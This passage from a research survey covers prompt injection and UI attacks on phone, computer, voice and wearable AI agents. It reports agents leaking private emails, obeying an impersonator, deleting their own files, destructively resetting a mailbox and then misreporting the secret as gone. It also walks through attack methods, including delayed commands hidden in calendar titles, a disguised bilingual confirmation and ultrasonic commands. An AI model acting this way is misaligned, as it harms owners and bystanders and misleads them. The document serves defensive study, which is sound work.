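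Confirmation dialogs were much less effective when an earlier screen had given the agent a reason to agree. Agents approved deleting files in one of 60 trials when the dialog followed an unrelated screen, but in 34 of 60 when the notes app had first displayed a message that the cache was full and needed clearing. With that message, approval rates ranged from three in ten for two of the agents to ten in ten for AutoGLM.

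Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already found simpler versions of this weakness in *From Assistants to Adversaries*, which tested five open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, and four unnamed commercial agents. In one attack, a pop-up appeared a few milliseconds before the agent's tap. In another, an invisible window lay over the correct button and caught the tap. Each attack worked in all ten attempts on seven of the nine agents.

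### Permissions and Android's protections

The attacks need very different levels of access to the phone.

| Attack | What the attacker needs on the phone |
|---|---|
| Instructions in an email, message or calendar event | No app |
| Hidden text in the attacker's own app | An app with no special permission |
| Redirected taps | An app with no special permission; against some agents, permission to send notifications for attacks of several steps |
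| Reading text that certain agents type | An app with no special permission |
| Faint text or invisible windows over other apps | Permission to draw over other apps |
| Altered screenshots | Permission to change files in shared storage |
| A fake login page, or reading all typed text | An accessibility service that the owner has switched on |

Android's app sandbox stops a notes app from pressing buttons in a shopping app or reading its data. But it lets the notes app open the shopping app, as apps normally can, and it lets the agent press the buttons. The permission system doesn't prevent such attacks either, because the notes app doesn't need permission to send text messages if the agent sends them through the messaging app, which already has it.

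The redirected taps could also land on Android's own permission dialogs. Qian and colleagues got all six agents to grant the malicious app access to the photo album. Android deliberately makes users go through several menus to turn on accessibility services, but when the malicious app opened the right settings page, agents often completed the remaining steps. An app that starts with no special permissions could therefore acquire the ones that the more powerful attacks need.

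Defences against older screen attacks check for invisible or misleading windows, which action rebinding doesn't use. The app also contained very little of the suspicious code that malware scanners check for, and none of the 67 scanners on VirusTotal or the 48 on VirSCAN flagged it. Two other tools reported its links to the messaging app, and one of them rated its request to send notifications as dangerous, but many legitimate apps have similar links and make the same request.

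Some agents weaken Android's protections themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that three of the five agents they tested typed by sending some or all of the text to the keyboard as a broadcast, a type of message that any app on the phone can sign up to receive. A malicious app with no permissions captured the text in all 20 trials on each of the three. Two of them used broadcasts only for characters outside the basic Latin set, so they would expose a user who writes in Chinese much more than one who writes in English.

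The fake login page needs an accessibility service to detect when the agent opens the genuine app. It then covers that app within 50 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues asked five agents to log in to WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app, and all of them typed the credentials into the fake page in every trial.

### Screenshot-based and text-based agents

Wu and colleagues could compare text-only and picture-only agents in a single product, because Agent-D, one of the commercial agents they studied, has a mode for each. Pictures can't fool it in the text-only mode, and it never receives hidden labels in the picture-only mode.

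| Attack on Agent-D | Using screenshots | Using the list of elements |
|---|---|---|
| Fake buttons | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Instructions shown on the screen | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Changes to the list of elements | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Invisible window that catches taps | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The last attack worked in both modes because the agent chose the right button each time, but something else received the tap. The third attack mostly made the agent fail at its task, whereas the first two gave the attacker some control over what the agent did next. That makes the text mode look better for this product, but other text-based agents did follow instructions injected on the screen. AutoDroid did so in three of ten trials and DroidBot-GPT in two of ten, and both rely heavily on the list of elements.

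Li and colleagues designed their hidden decoy buttons for both types of agent. Averaged over models and tasks, the buttons misled the three text-only agents in 46%, 64% and 75% of cases, the screenshot-only agent in 67%, and the agent that used both in 84%. A second source of information could help an agent notice an attack, but only if the agent compares the two sources. Otherwise it gives the attacker another way to mislead the agent. The agents also differ in other ways, so their inputs may not explain the whole gap.

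Deivasigamani and colleagues isolated the effect of screenshots better by testing the same text-based agent, MobileRun, with and without them. Adding screenshots lowered the attack success rate in three of four comparisons, but the rate stayed above 40% in all four. With Gemma, it rose from 85% to 90% in the agent's simple mode and fell from 89% to 62% in the mode that plans before acting. With Qwen, it fell from 55% to 43% in the simple mode and from 58% to 51% in the planning mode.

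### How far the results apply to ordinary use

Most of these experiments used open-source agents that few phone owners have installed. Many of these agents require a debugging connection to a computer, which most people never set up. The attacks on AppAgent's screenshots and commands depend on this connection and wouldn't work against an assistant built into the phone.

Only one of the six studies, by Wu and colleagues, includes commercial agents, whose weaknesses differed from those of the research agents. All four commercial agents refused openly malicious requests, such as deleting every photo, which the research agents often obeyed. Three of the four also ignored on-screen instructions in every trial. Wu and colleagues suggest that these products rely more on fixed rules and less on the model's reasoning. But the agents treated the phone's other apps as genuine. All four opened a fake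 app that used the internal name of a real one, and all four sent requests to a malicious app that had registered the same type of link as a real one. One such link contained the start and destination of a journey, which could reveal where the user lives and works. The open-source agents didn't open apps in this way and were unaffected.

The fake-app test needed favourable conditions, since Wu and colleagues had first replaced the genuine apps on the phone. The results are from May 2025, before Google launched screen automation for Gemini, and none of the six studies tested that product. Google's list of permitted apps includes their signing certificates, which should make a fake app easy to detect. It is not known whether a redirected tap would work on Gemini's virtual display. Other researchers have attacked Gemini through messages, as the section on voice assistants describes.

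The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of agent. Replacing Gemma with Qwen in Mobile-Use cut the average attack success rate from 75% to 15%. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so their results for on-screen instructions may not apply to its successors. But the newer models in these studies were not reliably safer. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at completing tasks across several apps, but it was also the most easily misled in its group. None of the studies tested the most capable models available at the end of 2026.

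Better judgement would do little against action rebinding, because the model's decision is correct for the screen it was shown. A faster model would leave the attacker less time, but the malicious app needs only a moment to switch the screen. The agent would have to check the screen again immediately before each tap, and even that would leave a short gap between the check and the tap.

Hidden text and redirected taps both require a malicious app on the phone, which is probably their biggest practical limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who install apps only from well-vetted stores face less risk. The clean malware scans suggest that vetting might miss such an app, although Qian and colleagues didn't submit theirs to an app store. Instructions in messages and emails don't require a malicious app, so the results of Chen and colleagues are the most relevant to an ordinary owner.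 But their tests start after an attacker has sent something and the agent has opened it, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 47.5% is far higher than the chance that something will go wrong when an owner asks an agent to check the inbox.

The experiments also didn't include an owner who was watching the phone and could intervene. Someone looking at the phone would probably notice a shopping app replacing a notes app. But Qian and colleagues point out that a malicious app could wait until the motion sensors show that the phone is lying still, when its owner is less likely to be looking.

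Two phone manufacturers acknowledged Wu and colleagues' report and thanked them for it. Zhang and colleagues had more trouble reporting flaws. They contacted Tencent and Alibaba, whose researchers had developed some of the agents, but the companies' security teams did not clearly cover open-source research projects. The projects' pages offered no private way to report a flaw, so Zhang and colleagues wrote to public contacts and used outside reporting services. People who install such an agent may find that no one is clearly responsible for fixing it.

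These success rates can't be applied directly to iPhones. Deivasigamani and colleagues list iOS as future work. Zhang and colleagues say it needs a separate analysis and note that it doesn't let ordinary apps draw over others. Attacks that use invisible windows would therefore need a different method on an iPhone. But an email containing instructions doesn't depend on Android, and could reach any iPhone agent that reads the owner's mail.

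## Laboratory attacks on computer agents

An agent on a computer often has access to email, files, a shell and a browser at once, so an attacker who misleads it can do more than make it tap the wrong button. Some researchers let people attack a running agent however they like and record what goes wrong, while others repeat a fixed set of attacks and count how many succeed.

### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own virtual machines and email accounts and invited other researchers to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw and also communicated through the chat service Discord. They could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and edit the files that held their memories and standing instructions.

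Each agent had an owner who controlled its settings. Four agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, used the open model Kimi K2.5, and the other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried tactics such as impersonation, emotional pressure and hidden instructions. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven main cases, ten of them failures and one in which two agents helped each other download research papers. They add five cases in which agents mostly resisted.

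Several failures needed no technical trick. Doug and Mira ran shell commands and transferred files for people other than their owner, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One tester told Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the tester, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails. Jarvis refused to give a tester a social security number contained in an email. When the tester asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it without removing that number or a bank account number.

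Another tester changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the impersonation in the channel where they had already been talking, because the tester's Discord user ID had stayed the same. The tester then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted them as its owner. It deleted its memory and configuration files on request and gave the tester administrative access. In a follow-up after the two weeks, someone posing as the owner got Ash to email its contacts a defamatory warning about an invented person.

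The clearest indirect prompt injection used a document that Ash had helped to write:

1. A tester proposed a "constitution" for the Discord server, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file.
2. The document was on a website where the tester could change it without Ash noticing.
3. The tester added "holidays" on which special rules applied, and a list of banned members.
4. The tester reminded Ash to check the constitution, and Ash followed the new rules. It tried to get other agents to shut down, and removed people from the server.

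Ash also sent the link to another agent without any prompting, which could have spread the attack.

Some agents did damage while trying to be helpful. A tester emailed Ash a fictional password and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after several exchanges it offered to reset its whole email setup, and the tester agreed. Ash lost access to its mailbox and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. In another case, Ash had published six researchers' names without their consent, and one of the six used the mistake to demand more and more from it. Ash removed the names from its memory, then agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other users, until its owner told it to stay.

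Other failures wasted resources. After a tester told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages, the two agents kept exchanging messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. A request to monitor a file left two programs running with no end point. Ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each overloaded an email server. One failure involved no attacker. The service that supplied Quinn's model repeatedly cut off Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects and gave only "unknown error" as an explanation.

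The agents were better at resisting obvious attacks. One agent refused to spread encoded instructions to other agents, ignored commands written in an image, and dismissed text made to look as if it switched off its safety settings, across more than 14 variations. Another refused to forge an email's sender address. Jarvis would not alter stored emails directly, even though it shared storage with the mail server and the tester argued that its owner must have intended this.

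Two of the successes were less convincing. When someone emailed Doug and Mira claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, both agents rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that the email said was stolen. In the last case, Doug refused a request to move a file, while Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira that the tester was probing their systems, and Mira became more cautious.

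### Why open-ended tests can't give rates

Shapira and colleagues looked for possible failures and state that they did not try to estimate how often such failures occur. To calculate a rate, they would have needed to count failed attacks under the same conditions, but they did not record every failed attempt.

If several testers had tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one thought of opening a private channel, counting every attempt would give a low success rate. But anyone who had read about the method could start with the private channel and might succeed almost every time. The low rate would include failures from the search for an attack, so it could understate how often the attack works once it is known.

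The testers also didn't try the same attacks on every agent, so Ash's involvement in many of the worst cases doesn't show that Kimi K2.5 is less secure than Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had unusually broad permissions, although an OpenClaw agent on its owner's own computer would also have had access to all the files there by default.

Some of the problems are easier to fix than others. An owner could make impersonation on Discord harder by putting their permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions. Like David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Shapira and colleagues consider prompt injection a more fundamental problem. They don't examine OpenClaw's software flaws, which are a separate problem, and they leave open who should be responsible for the harm.

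### Counting successful injections

In controlled tests, researchers set the tasks, the attacks and the definition of success in advance. These tests mostly measure whether an agent obeys hidden instructions, so they would not record a failure if Jarvis sent private emails to someone who simply asked for them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. The agents wrote code, called tools or operated a computer. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and also pass a test of concealment. Of about 271,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

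The participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a stranger sending an email normally can't, so the test was harder for the models than ordinary use. But the 271,000 attempts include everyone's early experiments, so a finished attack may work much more often than 3.2% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models seldom worked on robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues also found that a model's family and training mattered more than its general capability.

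Small errors in how a test scores attacks can greatly change its results. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) compares two ways of scoring the same recorded runs. The attack success rate is 21.7% if any use of the tool that the attacker wanted counts as a success, but 1.2% if the agent must also use it with the attacker's arguments. For example, an agent that emails its owner's report to a colleague has used the email tool, but it hasn't sent anything to the attacker.

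Another fault removed 91% of the injected texts before the agent saw them, but the test still counted each one as an attempt, which would make an agent look safer than it was. In a third example, a model with a reported rate of 62.8% had a rate of zero in the corrected test, where it reached the injected content in 41 of 43 attacks and never obeyed it. With only 41 attempts, a model with a true rate of 7% would still score zero about one time in 20 (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05).

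Where the injected text appears may matter too. *INFUSE* (2026) is a benchmark of 40 tasks, such as fixing errors, managing files and deploying software. Some of its injections are already in a file when the agent starts, while others appear in error messages or program output as the agent works. Researchers can therefore measure whether an agent gives more weight to text that its own commands produced.

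### Results in developers' system cards

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran before release. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a benchmark based on the competition. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark with government institutes in Britain and the United States and several model developers. It has 28 scenarios in which attacks try to steal or destroy data, compromise a system or cause an unintended payment. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks from the competition that worked well across different models.

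| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Additional safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Off |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Off |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Off |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | Unknown |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5, 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its competitors through their public services, which may have had their own safeguards. It was also comparing its own product with theirs, though the attacks came from an outside company.

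A fixed collection of attacks can become too easy as developers learn to defend against it. Anthropic therefore also used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks by trying them out. Shade refined its attacks against earlier models in 40 coding scenarios, then attacked newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. The table below shows the share of all attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. The safeguards were probes that check each tool call's result for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

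| Model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, without reasoning | 17.44% (38 of 40) | 4.11% (26 of 40) |
| Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Opus 5, without reasoning | 0.41% (8 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Opus 5, with reasoning | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Sonnet 5, with reasoning | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 0.09% (5 of 40) |

Reasoning helped Opus 4.8 considerably but not Opus 5. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 did slightly better than Opus 5, although it belongs to Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line of models. This fits the competition's finding that other factors matter more than capability. Shade had practised on older models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better.

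Agents that operate a computer through its screen have been harder to protect. In February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat, a single attack on the screen-control agent succeeded 17.8% of the time with reasoning on and safeguards off. The rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards.

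According to Anthropic, Opus 5 also improved on Opus 4.8 in screen control. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also depend on the route of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when the attacker typed the injection into the chat and higher rates when it arrived through tools and outside content.

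### Repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The earlier calculation for a filter that catches 95% of attacks is one case of this formula.

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, one strong attack from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark got past the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, 4.7% of the time.

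| Attempts | If independent | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula is close for ten attempts but badly wrong for 100, probably because 4.7% is an average over situations in which the attacks' chances differ. Suppose the attacks had no chance in 37% of situations and a 7.5% chance per attempt in the other 63%. The average for one attempt would still be 4.7%, but the attacker would have succeeded in about 34% of situations after ten attempts and about 63% after 100, which almost matches the published results. The real mixture is surely more complicated, but the example shows why a hundred failures suggest that the next attempt will probably fail too.

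The results for Opus 5 follow the same pattern. If Shade's attempts had been independent, a 0.56% success rate would have led to at least one success in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but Anthropic observed successes in 13.

Real attacks differ from the formula in other ways. An attacker who sees how an agent responds can improve the next message, which raises the chance of success over time. One who can't see the response has to guess, and each new message gives the owner or the email provider another chance to notice. Anthropic makes this last point about its own tests, in which the attacker knows the scenario and risks nothing by trying again.

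### Progress and the remaining risk

The safest comparisons are between models that faced the same test. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. In the coding test with reasoning on, the share of successful attempts fell by a factor of more than 12. Comparing results from different cards can be misleading. Opus 4.6 had a perfect result in the coding test in February, but Shade's attacks succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios. It seems more likely that the attacks had improved than that the model had become so much worse.

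Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 in every prompt injection test but refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An agent that resists a stranger's hidden instructions may still carry out a harmful request from the person using it.

An owner's remaining risk depends mostly on how many attacks the agent encounters. An agent that reads 300 untrusted items a day, including emails, web pages and shared documents, reads about 110,000 a year. If one in 10,000 contained an attack as strong as those in the Gray Swan benchmark, the agent would encounter 11 attacks a year. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2% for Opus 5, where each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, and about 29% for GPT-5.6 Sol, where each has a 3.1%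 chance.

The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the benchmark's attacks are probably stronger than most real ones. But if a popular product had a million owners with the same exposure, a yearly risk of about 2% would mean that about 22,000 of them had an agent that obeyed an attacker at least once that year.

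## Attacks on voice assistants and wearables

A driver who asks an assistant to read out new messages doesn't see the text that reaches the model. If a message contains an attacker's instructions, the only warning may be an odd sentence in the spoken reply. An attacker can also deliver instructions through a calendar entry, a sound near the microphone or a sign in front of a camera. Unlike attacks that abuse an accessibility service, these don't need a malicious app on the phone. The best-documented cases involve Google's Gemini.

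### Calendar invitations

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. Yair works for the security company SafeBreach. In most of their demonstrations, the attacker needed only the victim's email address:

1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events.
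3. The component of Gemini that handles the calendar fetches the titles and passes them to the main model, which plans what the assistant does.
4. The instructions tell the main model to wait until the user says something common, such as "thanks", and then use a different tool.
5. The user thanks Gemini, and Gemini carries out the instructions.

The wait in step 4 got around a Google safeguard that stopped Gemini's components from starting one another. The calendar component couldn't open a window itself, but the main model could, and it still had the attacker's text in its context when the user next spoke.

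The researchers, who attacked only their own accounts, got Gemini to open the windows of a flat, turn on the boiler, delete a calendar event and read out abuse. They also got it to open a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location, send the titles of six meetings to an outside server, and join a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. Attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android. The paper lists 14 scenarios, but one is a memory attack that someone else had already demonstrated, and another is a self-spreading email that the paper describes as a possible extension.

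Nassi and colleagues rate 73% of the threats as high to critical. The rating combines the severity of the harm with the ease of the attack, but doesn't measure how often the attack works or how many people try it. Whether the attack works also depends on calendar settings, since users can choose to see invitations only from known senders or only after they respond. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) adds that the instructions take effect only when Gemini retrieves the calendar entry again, which isn't guaranteed.

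The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google responded by requiring more confirmations for sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly, and using classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google says all users had these defences before the research became public.

### Message notifications

Yair then looked for a way past the new defences. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (June 2026) describes an attack that starts with a message containing instructions for Gemini, sent through WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or any other app that produces notifications. Gemini receives the instructions when the user asks it to read the notifications aloud.

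In the simplest version, the attacker changes only what Gemini says. For example, Gemini could announce a fake message from the victim's manager. The attacker doesn't need to know a sender's name, because they could instruct Gemini to use the first real sender in the notifications.

Using Gemini's tools was harder. Gemini refused every delayed command of the kind that had worked in the calendar attack. But it opened the window if it had first asked "Do you want to open the window?" and the user had said yes. Yair inferred that Google's check compared the user's answer with Gemini's last output, and looked for a way to make the two match without the user noticing.

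The solution was to have Gemini produce two questions at once. In one version, it asked about the window in Chinese and then asked in English whether that was all the user needed. An English speaker would probably take the Chinese for a glitch and answer the second question. In another version, the question about the window was the text of a link, which Gemini displayed but didn't read aloud. The final version put the Chinese question inside the link, so the user heard only the harmless English question. When the user said "yes", Gemini treated the answer as permission to open the window.

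Voice made the attack easier because Gemini turns on the microphone after asking a question, which prompts the user to reply. On a screen, the user could at least have seen the link.

The method restored most of what the calendar attack had achieved, including control of home appliances and the Zoom call. It also made lasting changes that the earlier attack hadn't. Gemini saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory and scheduled a daily task to read the user's recent messages at 8 p.m. SafeBreach points out that this memory belongs to the whole Google account, so an attack on a phone could affect the same person's tablet or smart speaker.

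The Zoom demonstration was partly simulated. By then, Gemini refused web addresses that Google didn't classify as safe, so the attack needed an address classified as safe that redirected to Zoom. SafeBreach changed the test phone's settings so that SafeBreach's own domain pointed to a local server. The test shows that Gemini would follow such a redirect, but an attacker would still need to control a website that Google classifies as safe.

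SafeBreach reported the flaws on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier blocked the attacks. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that Google made the change on its servers and that the researchers found no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaws. SafeBreach still considers the design flawed because the model continues to receive trusted and outside text together.

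### Sounds that people miss

Researchers were attacking voice assistants with inaudible commands long before these assistants used language models. The best-known example is DolphinAttack, from 2017, which used ultrasound. The attacker starts with a recorded command x(t) and uses it to vary the strength of a tone too high for people to hear:

s(t) = [1 + m·x(t)] · cos(2πft)

Here f is the tone's frequency and m sets how strongly the command varies the tone. A microphone's output includes a small part proportional to the square of its input. Squaring s(t) produces (1 + m·x(t))²/2 at ordinary speech frequencies. Expanding that gives a term m·x(t), which is the original command scaled by m, so the microphone records the command even though people in the room hear nothing.

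DolphinAttack needed special equipment, but a 2023 attack called NUIT used ordinary loudspeakers at frequencies near the limit of hearing. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) improved the sound quality enough to send long instructions to language models, mainly to make them break their safety rules.

The older attacks usually assumed that nobody was talking to the device. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, tested hidden commands that play while the user is speaking. They disguised the commands in ten ways, including ultrasound, noise and foreign languages, and began them with phrases that sounded like an update to the task. They mixed the commands with ordinary requests and gave the recordings to 11 models with simulated tools.

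The average attack success rate was 69.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The lower rate is weak evidence that Flash-Lite is more secure, because it completed only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack. Across all the models, ultrasound worked 81.6% of the time, foreign speech 72.4% and whispering 5.8%. The attacks also reduced Gemini 3 Pro's success at the user's own request from 93% to 41%, which might make the user suspicious.

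The attack was harder in real rooms. With the attacker's speaker half a metre from the phone, the average success rate fell from 69% directly in front to 28% at a right angle. Liu and colleagues also had 20 volunteers talk to ByteDance's Doubao phone. Ultrasonic commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. In one demonstration, the phone shared its live location and texted the link to the attacker. But the ultrasound came from a signal generator, an amplifier and a special speaker, which would be hard to use unnoticed in a café.

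An attacker can also hide a command in a recording that the user gives the assistant, such as a meeting or an online video. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings slightly, with changes that sound like room echo. Calculating these changes requires access to a model's internal parameters, but recordings made using open models also worked on related commercial ones. These recordings caused unauthorised tool use in 58% of trials on a Microsoft model and in 65% and 41% on two Mistral models. The rates cover only recordings that had already worked on the open models and were sent as data over the internet, so they don't apply to sound played near a phone or a pair of glasses.

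### Text in front of smart glasses

Attackers can use printed text against wearables that have cameras. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed printed instructions in real rooms and took more than 200 photos of them with Meta's smart glasses. They gave the photos to 12 models, along with questions a wearer might ask. For example, a blind wearer might ask whether the way ahead is safe when a sign beside the stairs instructs the model to answer that the floor is flat.

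The table shows how often the attack succeeded for six of the models, using brightly lit photos taken from up to two metres away.

| Model | Refuses to describe the scene | Gives the wrong exit direction | Misses the danger of stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 54% | 0% |
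| Llama 3.2 11B | 0% | 35% | 0% |

Most of the percentages differ by multiples of about four points, which suggests around 26 photos per task, so small differences mean little. The large differences show that a model can resist one instruction and obey another. All of these models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

Distance affected the attack's success more than light or viewing angle did. Across all tasks, the success rate fell from 67% at one metre to 29% at 2.5 metres for Qwen3-VL-235B, and from 26% to zero for GPT-4o. An attacker would therefore need large text or a place where people pass close to the sign. Some signs were in Chinese or German, which the wearer might not understand, and others used fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light.

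Li and colleagues used the glasses only as a camera. They didn't test Meta's own assistant, and the models could only answer questions, not use tools. *Evil Vizier* (2025) comes closer to testing a real product because it attacked the assistant on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. Text in view stopped the assistant from describing the scene and made it say "hello" instead. A fake advertisement made it relay a promotion. These proofs of concept changed what the assistant said but did not make it act in another app.

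### What changes when the device is worn

China already includes wearables in its approval process for devices sold with agents, but there is very little direct evidence about attacks on wearables. The glasses experiments produced wrong or unwanted answers, and none showed a sign making an agent send a message or spend money. The conclusion that a sign could do so is an inference from the glasses results and the attacks on phones, where injected text did lead to actions.

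There is even less evidence for watches and earphones. *AegisAgent* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 prompt injection attacks on five systems that use language models to recognise a person's activity from wearable sensors. The tests used public datasets, and the systems interpret data rather than operate apps. The experiments with hidden speech used phones or audio files. The distances and angles they measured may not apply to earphones, because an earphone's microphone is in a different position from a phone's and the wearer's head may block some of the sound.

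Another gap is that none of these experiments attacked the link to the phone. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of agents that process sound, describe how such a link could fail in theory. A system that splits its work between devices might attach a request to the wrong user, or switch to a backup route with weaker rules when the usual one is unavailable. They say such failures remain largely untested in audio agents.

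Wearables also sense more of what happens around their owner. Unlike a phone in a pocket, glasses may capture every poster and face the wearer looks at. An agent that listens continuously can treat a friend's remark or a television advertisement as part of a request. It therefore has to work out who spoke, whether they were talking to it, and whether they are allowed to ask for that action. Recognising the owner's voice only helps establish who spoke, and a good imitation can defeat it.

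Bystanders can be harmed without using the device. The glasses may send their words or faces to a model, and bystanders have no settings of their own to change. In tests by Li and colleagues, a printed instruction made Gemini 3 Flash describe a person negatively in 92% of cases, and the person in the photo would have no way of knowing.

If the glasses rely on a phone to act, they may also rely on permissions that the owner granted on the phone long before. An owner who let the assistant send messages from the phone probably did not consider that text on a street sign, seen through the glasses, could cause it to send one.

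### Confirmation without a screen

Asking the user to confirm a risky action is a common defence, but it works only if the user knows what the action is. Suppose an agent on smart glasses has prepared a €64 payment to the wrong account and asks, "Shall I pay the electricity bill?" The wearer has no reason to refuse. Reading out the payee and account number would help, but few people would check a long number by ear while walking.

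In the notification attack, the user also answered a different question from the one Gemini's check used. A safer runtime would write the question itself from the exact tool call and speak all of it in the user's language. It could also require an answer that names the action, such as "open the window", instead of accepting "yes". An attacker who can play hidden speech might still supply that answer.

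Moving the confirmation to the phone's screen avoids some of these problems, but the wearer has to take out the phone. Nassi and colleagues suggest a countdown with a cancel button, and a way to reverse actions. They left the countdown out of their estimate of how much defences reduce the risk, because it relies on the user to stop the attack. Some actions can't be fully reversed. The system can close a window that an attacker opened, but it can't undo a stranger's viewing of a video.

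An agent could ask for confirmation only when it detects a second voice. Liu and colleagues built a defence that separates overlapping voices and blocks a command that seems to come from someone other than the user. They tested it on harmless requests mixed with background noise. The false alarm rate was at most 1.5% with noise from a bus, a station, traffic or a park, but 14% with noise from a cafeteria and 35% with noise from an office meeting. If the agent asked for confirmation instead of blocking the command, a user in a meeting would have to confirm about one in three ordinary requests.

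## Security flaws disclosed in released agents

Google fixed the flaws in Gemini on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. When people run an agent on their own computers, each owner has to install the developer's fix. Open-source projects publish their code and usually their security advisories, which makes their flaws easier to study. OpenClaw, the agent in *Agents of Chaos*, published hundreds of advisories in the first months of 2026.

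### OpenClaw's rise and design

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the software in November 2025, and its early users knew it as Clawdbot. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, Steinberger changed the name on 27 January 2026 at the request of Anthropic, whose model is called Claude. He replaced the new name, Moltbot, with OpenClaw three days later.

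The number of users grew quickly in the same weeks. The University of Hong Kong's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* (2026), which reproduces a report by the security company OX Security, gives an estimate of 300,000 to 400,000 users in early February, based on download counts. By early May, Snyk, a company that tracks flaws in open-source packages, counted about 1.6 million downloads a week. That figure can't be converted directly into a number of users, because automated systems also download packages and one person may download every update.

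An owner talks to OpenClaw through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The gateway, a program on the owner's computer, connects these chats to the model and the local tools. According to Tenable, another security company, those tools include ones that read and write files and run commands, and the sandbox is optional. The owner changes settings on a control page in the browser. The browser stores a token, a secret string that the gateway uses to check that the page belongs to the owner.

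OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* found that the program also kept passwords and keys for other services in unencrypted files, and that these could remain in backups after being deleted. Anyone who took over the gateway could therefore get the owner's messages and files, and could use the passwords and keys to get into other accounts.

### The one-click flaw

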